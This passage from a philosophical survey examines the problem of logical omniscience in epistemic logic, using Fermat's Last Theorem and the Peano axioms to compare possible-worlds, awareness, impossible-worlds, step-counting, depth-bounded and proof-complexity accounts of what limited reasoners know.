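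Dogramaci would advise a lone follower of an unusual rule to give it up as a basic rule. Once his colleagues have checked enough of his results, he can go on believing what strikes him as true, but on the basis of his known good record, which is a reason everyone accepts. An alien who came to live among humans could follow this advice and keep her belief in Fermat's Last Theorem. The aliens who stayed home already share the Fermat rule and can trust each other's reports about sums of powers, so coordination gives them no reason to change.

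## Logical omniscience in the logic of knowledge

Schechter's aliens infer FLT from the Peano axioms in a single step. In the standard logic of knowledge, anyone who knows the axioms already knows FLT, so no inference is needed. The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka set out this logic in his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief* and noticed the problem himself. Logicians have been trying to fix it since. A good fix would count the concertgoer as knowing that Martha Argerich is playing without also counting a number theorist in 1990 as knowing FLT.

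### Knowledge as ruling out possibilities

On Hintikka's account, to know something is to have information that rules out every possibility in which it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates this with Zoe, who can hear a hen clucking in a yard she cannot see. The yard may also contain a dog, which never barks. There are four possibilities: a hen and a dog, only a hen, only a dog, or neither. The clucking rules out the last two. Zoe knows there is a hen, because both remaining possibilities include one. She does not know whether there is a dog, because only one of those possibilities includes a dog.

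Logicians call these possibilities possible worlds. A world is accessible from a world w if it is compatible with the information the agent has at w. Kφ means "the agent knows that φ", and it is defined to be true at w if and only if φ is true at every world accessible from w.

Two principles follow:

- **Distribution axiom:** if the agent knows that φ implies ψ, and she knows φ, then she knows ψ.
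- **Necessitation rule:** if φ is a theorem of the logic, then so is Kφ.

The first holds because ψ must be true at any world where both φ and "if φ then ψ" are true, so if both are true at every accessible world, ψ is too. The second holds because a theorem is true at all worlds, including the accessible ones.

Now suppose, as the specialists expect, that first-order PA proves FLT, and that the logic of knowledge includes first-order logic. A derivation is finite, so it uses only finitely many of PA's axioms, say A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ. An agent who knows these axioms knows FLT, by the following argument:

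1. Since FLT is derivable from the axioms, the long conditional "if A₁, then if A₂, then … if Aₙ, then FLT" is a theorem of first-order logic.
2. By the necessitation rule, the agent knows this conditional.
3. She knows A₁, so by the distribution axiom she knows what is left of the conditional when A₁ is removed. After n uses of the axiom, only FLT is left, and she knows it.

The argument holds however long the derivation is and whether or not anyone has found it. Philosophers disagree about other principles, such as whether people who know something always know that they know it, but rejecting those would not avoid the conclusion, because distribution and necessitation hold in every model of this kind, whichever worlds are accessible from which.

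The result is even stronger if arithmetic is the same at every possible world, as most philosophers think. FLT is then true at every world, so even a person who has never heard of the Peano axioms knows the theorem.

"Logical omniscience" now covers several such results. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, lists seven, including knowledge of every logical truth and knowledge of everything logically equivalent to what one knows. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) raises the corresponding problem for ignorance. All logical truths are logically equivalent, so if ignorance carries over between equivalent statements, a person who is ignorant of the long conditional about FLT must also be ignorant of "if it is raining, it is raining".

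Hintikka at first kept his logic and reinterpreted it. A number theorist in 1990 might have said "I know the axioms, but I don't know whether FLT is true". Hintikka would call this statement indefensible, because she could not reasonably maintain it after seeing a proof. Roderick Chisholm replied that such a statement can be true, and that any criticism should be of her failure to draw the conclusion.

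Jago adds that it is hard to say what "indefensible" means here. If indefensibility depends on which arguments the agent would accept, it does not match the logic, since an intuitionist rejects some classical proofs and some sentences are too long for anyone to take in. If it means only that a proof exists, Hintikka has given no reason to connect the logic with knowledge. Many computer scientists treat the agents as idealised, or say that the logic describes what is implicit in a person's knowledge. That is harmless for some purposes, but the concertgoer's conclusion and FLT are equally implicit in what people know.

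### Closure under easy steps

An obvious repair is to say that people know only the easy consequences of what they know. A set of beliefs is closed under a rule if applying the rule to its members yields only members of the set. On this proposal, a reasonable person's knowledge is closed under each easy step, but not under logical consequence in general.

A short chain shows what happens. Write S(x) for the successor of x, so that 2 is S(1) and 1 is S(0). The Peano axioms for addition then give a three-step proof that 2 + 2 = 4:

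1. 2 + 2 = S(2 + 1), because adding the successor of 1 gives the successor of what one gets by adding 1.
2. 2 + 2 = S(S(2 + 0)), by the same axiom applied to 2 + 1.
3. 2 + 2 = S(S(2)), because adding zero changes nothing. S(S(2)) is 4.

Each step is easy, so someone who knows the axioms knows line 1, and therefore line 2, and therefore line 3. This is the right result, but the same reasoning applies to a chain of three million steps.

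To see this in general, take a derivation of FLT in a system of first-order logic whose only rule is modus ponens, as in some textbooks. Assume the agent knows the Peano axioms used in it and finds the logical axioms obvious. Suppose she knows every line before line k. Line k is either an axiom, which she knows, or follows by modus ponens from two earlier lines, which she also knows. The second case takes one easy step, so she knows line k either way. By induction on the length of the derivation, she knows every line, including the last, which is FLT.

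This argument does not mention possible worlds, and Jago (2013) concludes in *The Problem of Rational Knowledge* that the difficulty is not a by-product of Hintikka's framework. The number theorist in 1990 did not know FLT, so there must be a first line of the proof that she did not know, although she knew the lines it follows from by a single easy step. Jago calls such a failure an epistemic oversight. Whichever line we choose, we seem to imply that she missed something as simple as "the match is off".

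The sorites paradox has the same structure. In Jago's example, guests at a party help themselves to sweets. A guest who takes 3 is not greedy, but one who takes 1,000 is. It also seems that one more sweet could never make a guest greedy. If that were true, a guest who took 1,000 would not be greedy either. One of the claims of the form "if taking n is not greedy, neither is taking n + 1" must be false, but nobody can say which. In the derivation, claims of the form "if she knows these lines, she knows the next one" seem undeniable in the same way.

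One could object that the comparison confuses what a person knows with what she could easily come to know. If her mind wanders before she writes down the next line, perhaps she doesn't know it yet. Jago answers that people know many things they have never consciously considered. For example, when he plans next week, he knows that aliens will not abduct him before then. His rough test for such knowledge is whether a sincere and attentive person would say yes if asked, and people would say yes to the trivial consequences of what they know.

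But the test is less reliable for deductions than for aliens, because asking the question may prompt the person to take the step. Her answer would then show only that she can quickly come to know the next line. Logics that count reasoning steps, such as the one Bjerring and Skipper develop in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, allow for this possibility. The responses below are instead attempts to describe what a limited reasoner knows at one time.

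### Explicit belief, awareness and missing rules

In 1984 the computer scientist Hector Levesque separated explicit beliefs, which a person holds, from implicit beliefs, which include everything that follows from them. Implicit belief works as in Hintikka's logic, but explicit belief is defined using "situations" instead of possible worlds. A situation may leave a sentence unsettled or make both the sentence and its negation true. A person explicitly believes a sentence if it is true in every situation compatible with her explicit beliefs.

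This blocks the derivation of omniscience at the distribution axiom. In Levesque's logic, "it is raining" can be both true and false in a situation where "the match is off" is neither. "If it is raining, the match is off" means "either it is not raining or the match is off", which is true in that situation because "it is raining" is false as well as true. Both premises, "it is raining" and the conditional, are then true, but the conclusion "the match is off" is not. A person can therefore explicitly believe the premises without explicitly believing the conclusion.

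In this logic, someone who knows the axioms therefore need not know FLT, but someone who knows the premises of a simple modus ponens need not know its conclusion either. Jago also objects to how the logic explains this failure, arguing that a rational person does not treat an open contradiction as a way things might be. Explicit beliefs are still closed under a weaker logic, so they include consequences that take a very long time to work out. *Epistemic Logics*, a chapter in a book on impossible worlds by Francesco Berto and Jago, concludes that moving to a weaker logic does not really solve the problem.

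Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed a different condition in 1987. Each agent has a set of sentences she is aware of, and she explicitly knows a sentence if she is aware of it and knows it implicitly. The derivation of omniscience then shows only that she knows FLT implicitly. She knows it explicitly only if she is also aware of it.

However, number theorists in 1990 were well aware of FLT in the ordinary sense. *Unawareness and Implicit Belief* (Elliott 2018) describes unawareness as the inability to entertain a proposition, and mathematicians had entertained this one for three and a half centuries. Counting people as aware of whatever they can express in words they understand does not help, because FLT needs no vocabulary beyond that of the axioms. Anyone who understood the axioms would then be aware of the theorem and explicitly know it.

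Fagin and Halpern can avoid this because their logic allows any set of sentences to be an awareness set. A modeller can leave out FLT, but she can also leave out "the match is off", and nothing in the logic justifies treating the two differently. To justify leaving out only FLT, she would already need to know which conclusions the person can reach.

*A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) changes the definition so that awareness and implicit knowledge are necessary for explicit knowledge but not sufficient. A number theorist can then be aware of FLT, know it implicitly and still not know it explicitly, which better describes the situation in 1990. Explicit knowledge in this logic is not closed under logical implication or even under logical equivalence. The logic still assumes that agents have a great deal of insight into their own knowledge, which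 the paper acknowledges is a separate assumption that is too strong for human beings.

Kurt Konolige's 1986 deduction model of belief describes an agent by a stock of sentences and a set of inference rules, without using possible worlds. She believes whatever the rules can derive from the stock. If the rules are incomplete, some logical consequences of the stock will be missing from her beliefs. The model avoids the necessitation rule because she need not believe every logical truth. It also allows agents to differ in reasoning ability.

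But Konolige's agent believes everything her rules can derive, however long the derivation is. If she has modus ponens and enough logical axioms, she believes FLT as soon as she believes the Peano axioms. To prevent this, we would have to take away a rule. That might be a good way to model a beginner who has never learned to argue by contradiction, but a number theorist in 1990 had mastered all the rules of logic that a derivation of FLT would need and still didn't have the derivation.

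### Divided belief states

Robert Stalnaker keeps Hintikka's possible worlds but describes mathematical ignorance differently. For him, the content of a belief is the set of possible worlds at which it is true. FLT and "0 = 0" are true at all possible worlds, so they have the same content, and anyone who believes the second believes the first. On this view, the number theorist did not know a fact about language, namely that the sentence she used to state Fermat's claim expresses a truth. This fact is contingent, since "plus" could have meant something else.

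But she knew what "plus" and the other words in the sentence meant, and she knew the rules for combining them. The sentence is true in every possible world where these facts about language hold. So if she has all of these facts in mind together, Hintikka's definition implies that she knows the sentence is true.

Stalnaker therefore also needs the idea that people's beliefs are divided into separate states, which guide them in different situations. David Lewis reports that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs contradict each other, but he never used all of them at once. On this view, a person may believe p in one state and "if p then q" in another, and believe q in neither. The distribution axiom holds within each state but fails for the person's beliefs as a whole.

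This describes part of the history of FLT. Mathematicians knew a good deal about both Fermat's equation and elliptic curves before Frey connected the two. Combining separate pieces of information can be a real achievement.

It cannot be the whole explanation. Jago imagines someone attempting a difficult derivation with all her premises written on one page. She has them in mind together but still does not know most of what follows from them. He then supposes that she joins the premises into one long conjunction and believes it. The conjunction must belong to a single belief state, and that state includes all its consequences. A mathematician would then believe FLT as soon as she believed a conjunction of the right axioms of PA.

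Stalnaker could reply that information on the same page need not be in the same belief state. The number theorist might have a separate state for each small group of consequences she can work out together. But we would then have to use the deductions she can make to decide how her beliefs are divided, so the divisions could not explain why she can make those deductions and not others.

### Impossible worlds

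By the 1970s Hintikka had changed his mind about the source of the problem. *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* (Hintikka 1975) drops the assumption that every world compatible with what a person knows is logically possible. A number theorist in 1990 had to take seriously the possibility that Fermat's equation had a solution. It has no solution in any possible world, but it has one in an impossible world that looks possible because its contradictions are well hidden. If this world is accessible to her, the long conditional about FLT is false at an accessible world, and the necessitation rule fails.

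Hintikka wanted to admit only worlds whose contradictions a competent reasoner might miss. He used an idea that Veikko Rantala developed in 1975, in which reading a quantified sentence is like drawing objects from an urn. "Something is red" takes one draw, and "Whatever x and y one draws, one can then draw a red z" takes three. In an ordinary model, the same objects are available at every draw, but in Rantala's urn models they can change between draws.

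Jago's 2006 paper describes an urn containing two objects, a and b. Either can be drawn on the first two draws, but only a can be drawn on the third. Suppose only b is red. Then "something is red" is true, but the version of that sentence with three draws is false, although it follows from the first in ordinary logic. A reasoner who considers only sentences with at most two draws will never notice anything wrong with this world. Hintikka proposed that worlds with changes too deep for a person to notice should count as possible for her.

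The number of draws is a poor measure of difficulty. The inference about the red object is trivial, even though it takes three draws to find the fault. Urn models also treat "and", "or" and "not" in the ordinary way, so a person in these models still knows every consequence of their knowledge that depends only on these words, including those whose proofs would take longer than a lifetime. Jago concludes that neither of Hintikka's responses to omniscience succeeds.

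Rantala's later models, from 1982, go much further by letting any sentence be true or false at an impossible world, regardless of the other sentences. Graham Priest calls such worlds open worlds, and Mai (2024) bases a logic of knowledge on them. Open worlds remove all forms of omniscience, but they also allow a person to know that it is windy and snowing without knowing that it is snowing.

*Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella, 2007) compares four approaches: impossible worlds, awareness, listing the sentences an agent knows, and giving the agent an algorithm that works out what she knows. It shows that in some settings the four are equally expressive and can describe every possible state of knowledge, though this changes in other settings, especially when probabilities are involved. So in the simplest cases we cannot choose between the approaches by which states they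 can describe. All four can describe a person who knows the axioms but not FLT, and also a person who never applies modus ponens. They need a restriction that allows the first person and excludes the second.

### Bjerring's impossibility result

Bjerring (2013), in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, investigates whether impossible worlds can provide this restriction. He takes his question from a letter in which Lewis wrote that he found himself reasoning about subtle impossibilities but rejected blatant ones, and that he did not understand how to draw the distinction. One of Bjerring's examples of a subtle impossibility is that Fermat's equation has a solution.

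Bjerring treats worlds as sets of sentences and restricts himself to propositional logic. A set of sentences is blatantly inconsistent if getting both a sentence and its negation takes at most one application of a rule. Other inconsistent sets are subtly inconsistent. For example, {A, if A then B, not-B} is blatantly inconsistent, because one use of modus ponens gives B. The set {A, B, if A then (if B then C), not-C} is subtly inconsistent, because deriving C takes two uses. A world is partial if, for some sentence, neither it nor its negation is true there.

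The result is that no collection of worlds meets all three of these conditions:

- **R1:** it contains impossible worlds.
- **R2:** it contains no partial worlds.
- **R3:** it contains no blatantly impossible worlds.

The second example shows why. A world that contains {A, B, if A then (if B then C), not-C} and is not partial must also contain either "if B then C" or its negation. If it contains "if B then C", then B gives C in one step, which contradicts not-C. If it contains the negation, then A gives "if B then C" in one step, which contradicts the negation. Either way, the world's subtle inconsistency becomes blatant.

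Bjerring's proof makes this general. Suppose a set of sentences contains exactly one of each sentence and its negation, and contains "if A then B" exactly when it lacks A or contains B. By a standard result, some assignment of truth values makes all its sentences true, so the set is consistent. An impossible world that is not partial must therefore break one of these two requirements, which can happen in three ways. It may contain both a sentence and its negation, which is already a contradiction. It may contain A, "if A then B" and not-B, which gives a contradiction after a single use of modus ponens. Or it may contain the negation of "if A then B" together with either not-A or B. Bjerring allows agents to infer both A and not-B from that negation in one step, so this case also gives a contradiction. He points out that slightly different rules would require a few more steps but leave the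 problem in place.

Bjerring expects similar results for stronger logics, and the derivation of FLT shows how one would be proved. Suppose a world is not partial, and that the logical axioms and the relevant axioms of PA are true at it but FLT is false. Then the derivation has a first line that is false at the world. That line is not an axiom, so it follows by modus ponens from two earlier lines, which are true at the world. The world therefore contains a one-step contradiction, however long the derivation is. The same argument showed that closure under easy steps leads to omniscience.

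If we give up R1, we are left with Hintikka's possible worlds and omniscient agents. Without R3, the framework again allows people to miss the simplest deductions. Bjerring thinks the most promising option is to give up R2 and allow partial worlds, and he notes that his theorem does not rule this out.

Bjerring also describes a difficulty: a useful theory would have to exclude worlds that leave too much unsettled, and he does not know how to say how much is too much. For example, a partial world at which "A and B" is true and every other sentence is unsettled contains no contradiction. But if this world is possible for someone who knows "A and B", she need not know A, or even "if A then A".

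### Whether competence has a sharp limit

Jago accepts partial worlds. He replies that no sharp line separates blatant impossibilities from subtle ones, just as no exact number of sweets separates greedy guests from others. He first proposed this reply in *Logical Information and Epistemic Space* (2009) and developed it in his 2013 paper. He also tries to explain why it still seems so wrong to say that someone has missed a trivial consequence.

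In the 2013 paper, a world has a list of sentences it represents as true and a list of sentences it represents as false. Some sentences may be on neither list. Jago ranks each impossible world by the number of lines in the shortest proof, in a particular system of rules for the logical words, that the world is impossible. If the same sentence is on both lists, the rank is 1. If A and "if A then B" are on the first list and B is on the second, the rank is 3. Logically possible worlds have infinite rank. The higher a world's rank, the more reasonable it is to treat it as possible, and the rank at which this becomes reasonable is vague.

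For any choice of this limit, a conclusion is a trivial consequence of some premises if no world above the limit represents the premises as true and the conclusion as false. With a limit of 3, B is a trivial consequence of A and "if A then B". Not-A is a trivial consequence of "if A then B" and not-B only if the limit is at least 5. A trivial consequence of a trivial consequence is not always trivial, so the definition is not equivalent to ordinary logical consequence.

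A world above the limit may still leave a trivial consequence unsettled. Jago therefore lets it be partly indeterminate which worlds are accessible to a person. A claim is determinately true if it is true on every acceptable way of specifying the accessible worlds. His main theorem is that if A is a trivial consequence of things a person determinately knows, then either she knows A or it is indeterminate whether she does.

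Suppose that someone determinately knows the axioms used in the proof that 2 + 2 = 4, and that line 1 is a trivial consequence of them. The theorem implies only that she does not determinately fail to know line 1. If it is indeterminate whether she knows line 1, the theorem implies nothing about line 2, because it applies only to consequences of what she determinately knows. The same is true of a derivation of FLT. The number theorist may clearly know the axioms and clearly not know FLT, with a stretch of borderline cases in between. The induction fails because determinate knowledge does not pass automatically from each line to the next.

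Jago adds that people should not assert what is indeterminate. We can truly say that the number theorist missed a trivial consequence somewhere, but we can never properly say of any particular line that she missed it. This is why closure under easy steps seems hard to deny, although Jago thinks it is false.

On this account, it could be false, though never determinately false, that a person who knows that it is windy and snowing knows that it is snowing. The account therefore still allows Bjerring's example of an almost empty partial world. Jago's theorem only prevents us from using the example to say that someone is definitely ignorant.

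The theorem also depends heavily on which ways of specifying the accessible worlds count as acceptable. For any sentence A that no accessible world represents as false, Jago includes a specification that removes the impossible worlds where A is unsettled. On that specification, the person knows A, so she cannot determinately fail to know it. Jago wanted to avoid models that simply stipulate the desired principle, but this definition comes close to stipulating it. The ranking has a more independent motivation, since it explains why an accessible world may represent FLT as false but not "the match is off".

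However, Jago's ranking does not always match what people find hard. His system leaves out the cut rule, which lets one prove a lemma once and then rely on it. Proofs without this rule can be enormously longer, so a consequence that mathematicians reach quickly through a good lemma may look very remote. Jago says that he is measuring a rational standard based on the meanings of the logical words, not psychological difficulty. By that standard, the distance from the Peano axioms to FLT is the same for human beings as for Schechter's aliens, however easy the aliens find the Fermat rule.

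## Measuring how far a limited reasoner can deduce

Jago's ranking puts the Peano axioms and FLT equally far apart for everyone. Other theories consider how much effort a particular reasoner needs to get from one to the other. They replace "everything that follows from her beliefs" with "everything she can deduce from her beliefs", so each theory needs a unit of effort and a way to count the units. A good measure would put the concertgoer's conclusion close to her premises, and FLT much further from the axioms than a number theorist in 1990 could get.

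### Reasoning by the clock

Logicians normally ask whether a statement is a theorem, not how long a reasoner would take to derive it. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis (1990), in *Reasoning Situated in Time I*, compare this to putting every theorem into a "final tray" and studying only the tray. They complain that theories like Konolige's and Levesque's only leave some conclusions out of the tray, and that the reasoner still reaches the rest instantly.

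In their own theory, step logic, a reasoner starts with no beliefs. At each time step she takes in any new observations and draws every conclusion that one application of her rules yields from her beliefs at the previous step. Suppose she observes p, "if p then q" and "if q then r" at step 1. By modus ponens she believes q at step 2 and r at step 3. At step 2 she does not yet believe r, although it follows from what she believes.

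She can also notice her own ignorance, one step late. In the most developed version of the logic, if a statement is part of one of her beliefs at step 1 but is not itself a belief, she concludes at step 2 that she did not know it at step 1. She cannot conclude that she does not know it now, because looking through her beliefs takes a step, and they may have changed by then. In 1990, for example, number theorists knew from Ribet's work that if a certain class of elliptic curves is modular, then FLT is true. A step-logic reasoner with this belief and no proof of FLT would know that she had not known the theorem one step earlier.

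The simplest version covers only propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". The modeller adds the logical axioms gradually, short ones first, so that the reasoner never has infinitely many beliefs. She comes to believe "If p, then if p, then p" at step 3, for example, and eventually believes every tautology. The modeller could add the axioms of PA in the same way and give her rules for "all" and "some". If PA proves FLT, she would then come to believe the theorem at some definite step.

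However, the number of that step would be a poor measure of how much work the derivation takes, because she draws all the available conclusions at once. Suppose 1,000 conditionals lead from p₀ to p₁₀₀₀. With modus ponens alone, she needs 1,000 ticks. If she may also infer "if p then r" from "if p then q" and "if q then r", she needs only 10, because the number of links her longest conditional spans doubles at every tick. A derivation of FLT with millions of lines might take only a few dozen ticks if it branched in a way that let her derive many lines at once.

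The difficulty is instead the number of beliefs. A reasoner who starts with ten beliefs and may join any two of them with "and" has more than 12,000 two ticks later, and about 147 million one tick after that. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis's program for the simplest version, running on a 1980s personal computer, slowed down badly at an early step because it had derived so many theorems. They accept that a realistic reasoner should use only a small number of beliefs at once.

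### Belief after n steps

Bjerring and Skipper count single applications of a rule instead of ticks. They accept the argument that a person whose beliefs are closed under easy steps believes everything that follows from them, so they separate what she believes from what she can come to believe. A competent reasoner who believes that it is snowing, and that she should wear a winter jacket if it is, may not yet believe that she should wear one. But if someone asks her, she makes the inference and says yes at once.

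Their logic has a set R of inference rules and an operator ⟨n⟩, which means "after some n steps of reasoning". As in Hintikka's later work, a person believes what is true at every world accessible to her, and some of these worlds are impossible. Any incomplete or inconsistent set of sentences counts as an impossible world. An n-expansion of such a world keeps all its sentences and may add others that the rules yield from them within n applications. For example, take a world that contains only "if p then q" and "not q". If R includes modus tollens, the rule of inferring "not p" from those two premises, then one 1-expansion of the world adds "not p". The person believes a statement after some n steps if every world accessible to her has an n-expansion that contains it. (Possible worlds already contain all their consequences, so they have no expansions except themselves.)

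The paper's main theorem adds up the steps of reasoning. If a person can believe p after one step and "if p then q" after two, she can believe q after 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps, the last being modus ponens. In step logic, a reasoner who had p at step 1 and the conditional at step 2 would have q at step 3, because she can work on both premises at the same time.

A person who can easily take five steps may believe the Peano axioms without being able to reach FLT, but she can still draw the concertgoer's conclusion, which takes one step. The model also explains how a patient teacher could lead her through an entire derivation with a long enough series of questions. After taking five steps she is in a new state, from which she can take five more. She is still not omniscient at the start, because she cannot easily do then what she could do from a later state. In a forerunner of this model, Rasmussen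 similarly holds that a limited reasoner's knowledge need not obey any closure principle except the trivial one that she knows what she knows, although we can still expect her to do some reasoning.

The weakness of this definition is that a conclusion is within reach if some series of n steps leads to it, even though the reasoner may not know which series. With 20 possible inferences at each of five steps, she would have 3.2 million routes to try. Bjerring and Skipper claim that she can immediately form a belief in any conclusion these routes lead to. This is plausible when n is very small or when the question itself suggests the right route, but not in general.

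They deliberately leave both R and n open. An experienced logician may see at once that "if not q then not p" entails "not both p and not q", while a first-year student has to work it out, so the modeller can give the logician richer rules or more steps. If R contains only modus tollens, no reasoner can deduce anything beyond "not p" in the example above, however large n is. If R contains the Fermat rule, a reasoner reaches FLT in about as many steps as Schechter's aliens need for their four-line proof.

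### Counting assumptions instead of steps

A long argument can be easy to follow if each line uses only information the reader already has. In *Semantics and proof-theory of depth bounded Boolean logics*, D'Agostino, Finger and Gabbay (2013) therefore measure difficulty by how deeply a reasoner must nest temporary assumptions, rather than by the number of steps.

At depth 0 she makes no assumptions. She can use modus ponens and modus tollens, join statements with "and" or take them apart, and infer q from "p or q" and "not p". Now give her three premises: "p or q", "if p then r" and "if q then r". She cannot reach r at depth 0, because she has neither p nor q on its own. She has to reason by cases:

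1. Suppose p is true. Then r follows by modus ponens.
2. Suppose p is false. Then q is true, because at least one of the two is, and r follows again.
3. Since p is either true or false, r is true.

The argument uses the principle of bivalence (that every statement is true or false) once, so r has depth 1. The depth rises to 2 if the reasoner has to split one of the cases again while the first assumption is still in force. The paper calls what she supposes "virtual information" because she uses it without possessing it.

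For any fixed depth, a computer can decide in polynomial time what follows at that depth, meaning that the number of operations grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem. Together, the levels make up classical propositional logic, so every valid argument in it has some finite depth. But Cook's theorem, from 1971, implies that a computer can test every argument in propositional logic in polynomial time only if P = NP, which means that whenever a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, it can also find one in polynomial time. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP.

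Moving to a weaker logic does not achieve this. D'Agostino and Solares-Rojas point out in *Tractable depth-bounded approximations to FDE and its satellites* that FDE is co-NP complete, and so as hard in the worst case as classical logic. FDE is the logic behind Levesque's explicit beliefs, so his reasoners would also need unrealistic computing power. D'Agostino and Solares-Rojas apply depth limits to FDE as well.

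The measures considered so far often disagree about the same inference:

| Inference | Ticks in step logic | Rule applications | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One use of modus ponens | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 uses of modus ponens in a row | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Joining eight statements in pairs with "and" | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| From "p or q", "if p then r" and "if q then r" to r | 1, given a rule for cases | 1, given a rule for cases | 1 |

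The second row matters most for FLT. A chain of a million uses of modus ponens still has depth 0, although no human could hold it in mind. If PA proves FLT, then FLT can be derived from a finite list of axioms using only modus ponens, so anyone who took that list as premises could reach FLT at depth 0. All the difficulty would lie in compiling the list and in the length of the chain, which depth does not measure.

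FLT needs quantifiers, which propositional logic lacks. *Towards Depth-Bounded Natural Deduction for Classical First-order Logic* (D'Agostino, Larese and Modgil) extends the hierarchy to quantifiers using Hintikka's ideas. Its measure is again based on a single rule of reasoning by cases. A mechanical method can decide what follows at each level of the hierarchy, though none can do so for first-order logic as a whole. *Extending Depth-Bounded Reasoning to First-order Logic* (D'Agostino, Larese and Modgil, 2025) develops the approach with an account of what quantifiers mean in terms of the information a reasoner has.

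This work concerns first-order logic in general, not arithmetic. To apply it to PA, one must supply arithmetical axioms as premises and, since induction is a schema with infinitely many instances, choose which instances to include. For any choice that suffices to prove FLT, the theorem should appear at some finite depth. Nobody seems to have calculated such a depth, and the propositional case gives little reason to expect that a small depth would mean an easy proof.

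### A short proof in one system and an impossible one in another

Counts of steps also depend on the proof system, though for the standard textbook systems of propositional logic the dependence is limited. Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow proved in the 1970s that one can translate a proof from any of these systems into any other with at most a polynomial increase in length.

An example that George Boolos published in 1987 shows how badly the comparison fails elsewhere. Jeffrey Ketland, a philosopher at the University of Warsaw, presents it with a machine-checked proof. Three of the five premises describe a function F on the positive integers:

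- F(x, 1) = 2.
- F(1, y + 1) = F(1, y) + 2.
- F(x + 1, y + 1) = F(x, F(x + 1, y)).

The other two premises are that 1 has a property D, and that if a number has D, so does the next. The conclusion is that F(5, 5) has D.

The function grows very quickly. F(1, y) is 2y and F(2, y) is 2 to the power y. F(3, y) is a stack of y twos, each the exponent of the one below, so F(3, 4) is 65,536. F(3, 5) has 19,729 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. F(4, 4) is a stack of 65,536 twos, and F(5, 5) is far larger.

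The conclusion follows in first-order logic, since one could start from 1 and apply the last premise repeatedly until one reached F(5, 5). Shorter derivations exist, but in the first-order system that Boolos considered, the number of symbols in even the shortest is at least the value of an exponential tower of 65,536 twos, so no person or computer could write one down.

Yet in second-order logic, which allows statements about all sets of objects, there is a proof that fits on a few pages. Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and the successor of each of its members. Let N be the collection of objects that belong to every inductive set. By induction, F(x, y) is in N whenever x and y are. Since 5 is in N, F(5, 5) is too. The things with property D form an inductive set, so everything in N has D, including F(5, 5). Ketland needed 14 lemmas to prove this in Isabelle, a program for checking proofs.

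Kurt Gödel noticed in 1936 that stronger systems can make proofs enormously shorter. Boolos's example is especially problematic for measures that count steps, because the inference is valid in first-order logic and a reader can follow the short proof in a few minutes. If R contains only first-order rules, Bjerring and Skipper's model implies that no physically possible reasoner could reach the conclusion. The model gives the right answer only if its rules match the way people think about numbers.

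The number of steps from the Peano axioms to FLT is defined only relative to a particular formal system. A derivation from the second-order axioms, in a system that can reason about sets, might be much shorter than any derivation in first-order PA. Nobody knows how large the difference is for FLT.

### Finding a proof and checking one

Someone reading a proof only has to check that each line follows from earlier ones, while someone looking for a proof has to decide what to write next, usually among a vast number of possibilities. Wiles worked on FLT for about seven years before he announced a proof, but a computer can check the Lean proof line by line without any information about how it was found. Checking is still slow for a person, who would need about five months to get through the Lean proof's 13 million lines at one line a second, day and night.

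In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel asked how long a machine would need, at best, to find out whether a statement has a proof of length n. If the time grew only in proportion to n or n², he wrote, machines could take over mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions. A machine can check any proposed proof in polynomial time, but it can find one in polynomial time only if P = NP.

Sergei Artemov and Roman Kuznets use the length of proofs to define logical omniscience. Under the test they proposed in 2006, a logic of knowledge avoids omniscience if, whenever "F is known" is one of its theorems, F has a proof whose length stays below some fixed polynomial in the length of that theorem. Hintikka's logic fails, given some widely held assumptions in complexity theory, because "F is known" is a theorem whenever F is a tautology, even if F is short and its proof is very long.

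Their alternative is justification logic, which replaces KF with t:F, meaning that t is a justification for F. If u justifies "if p then q" and v justifies p, then the combined term u·v justifies q. A thousand successive uses of modus ponens therefore produce a term with a thousand dots. A claim to know a remote consequence can no longer be short, because it has to include a record of how the consequence was derived. Artemov and Kuznets prove that this kind of knowledge passes their test.

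The test applies to a whole system of logic, so FLT alone cannot settle whether a system passes. Any single proof, however long, falls within some polynomial bound, because the polynomial can include a huge constant. FLT does seem to illustrate the idea behind the test. "The axioms are known, so FLT is known" is a short sentence that leaves out an enormous proof, whereas t:FLT would display it, and in 1990 nobody could have written down a suitable t. The result is clearer for arithmetic as a whole. No computable function of a theorem's length limits the length of its shortest proof in PA. If one did, a machine could decide whether any given statement was a theorem by trying all proofs up to the limit, and no machine can do that.

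The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that philosophers should use computational complexity to understand knowledge. In his 2011 essay "Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity", he considers the largest prime then known, 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. "The next prime after that one" also describes exactly one number, but nobody would say that mathematicians knew it. Aaronson suggests the difference is that there is an efficient way to compute the number's digits from the first description, but no known efficient way to do so from the second. In the same way, knowing some axioms does not amount to knowing a theorem if deriving it from them would take an infeasible computation.

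This gives a good reason why a person can know the axioms of PA without being able to recognise their consequences in general. It is less helpful for a single theorem such as FLT, because complexity theory measures how the work grows as problems get larger. Whether FLT is true is just one question with a fixed answer, so a program that prints "yes" answers it immediately.

The Fermat rule also raises a problem about what counts as knowledge. If n has a hundred digits, a person cannot feasibly compare xⁿ + yⁿ with zⁿ by writing out the powers. The aliens answer "not equal" at once and are always right. If knowledge required only an efficient method that gives true answers, their method would be better than ours. We could try to exclude it by requiring them to prove that it is correct, but their own proof takes four lines.

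### What people find easy

Perhaps the unit of effort should come from psychology. In a typical experiment, participants read a conditional such as "if the letter is A, the number is 3", together with a second premise, and say whether a conclusion follows. Jonathan Evans, Stephen Newstead and Ruth Byrne reviewed many such experiments in their 1993 book *Human Reasoning*:

| Second premise | Conclusion | Valid? | Range of acceptance rates |
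|---|---|---|---|
| The letter is A | The number is 3 (modus ponens) | Yes | 89–100% |
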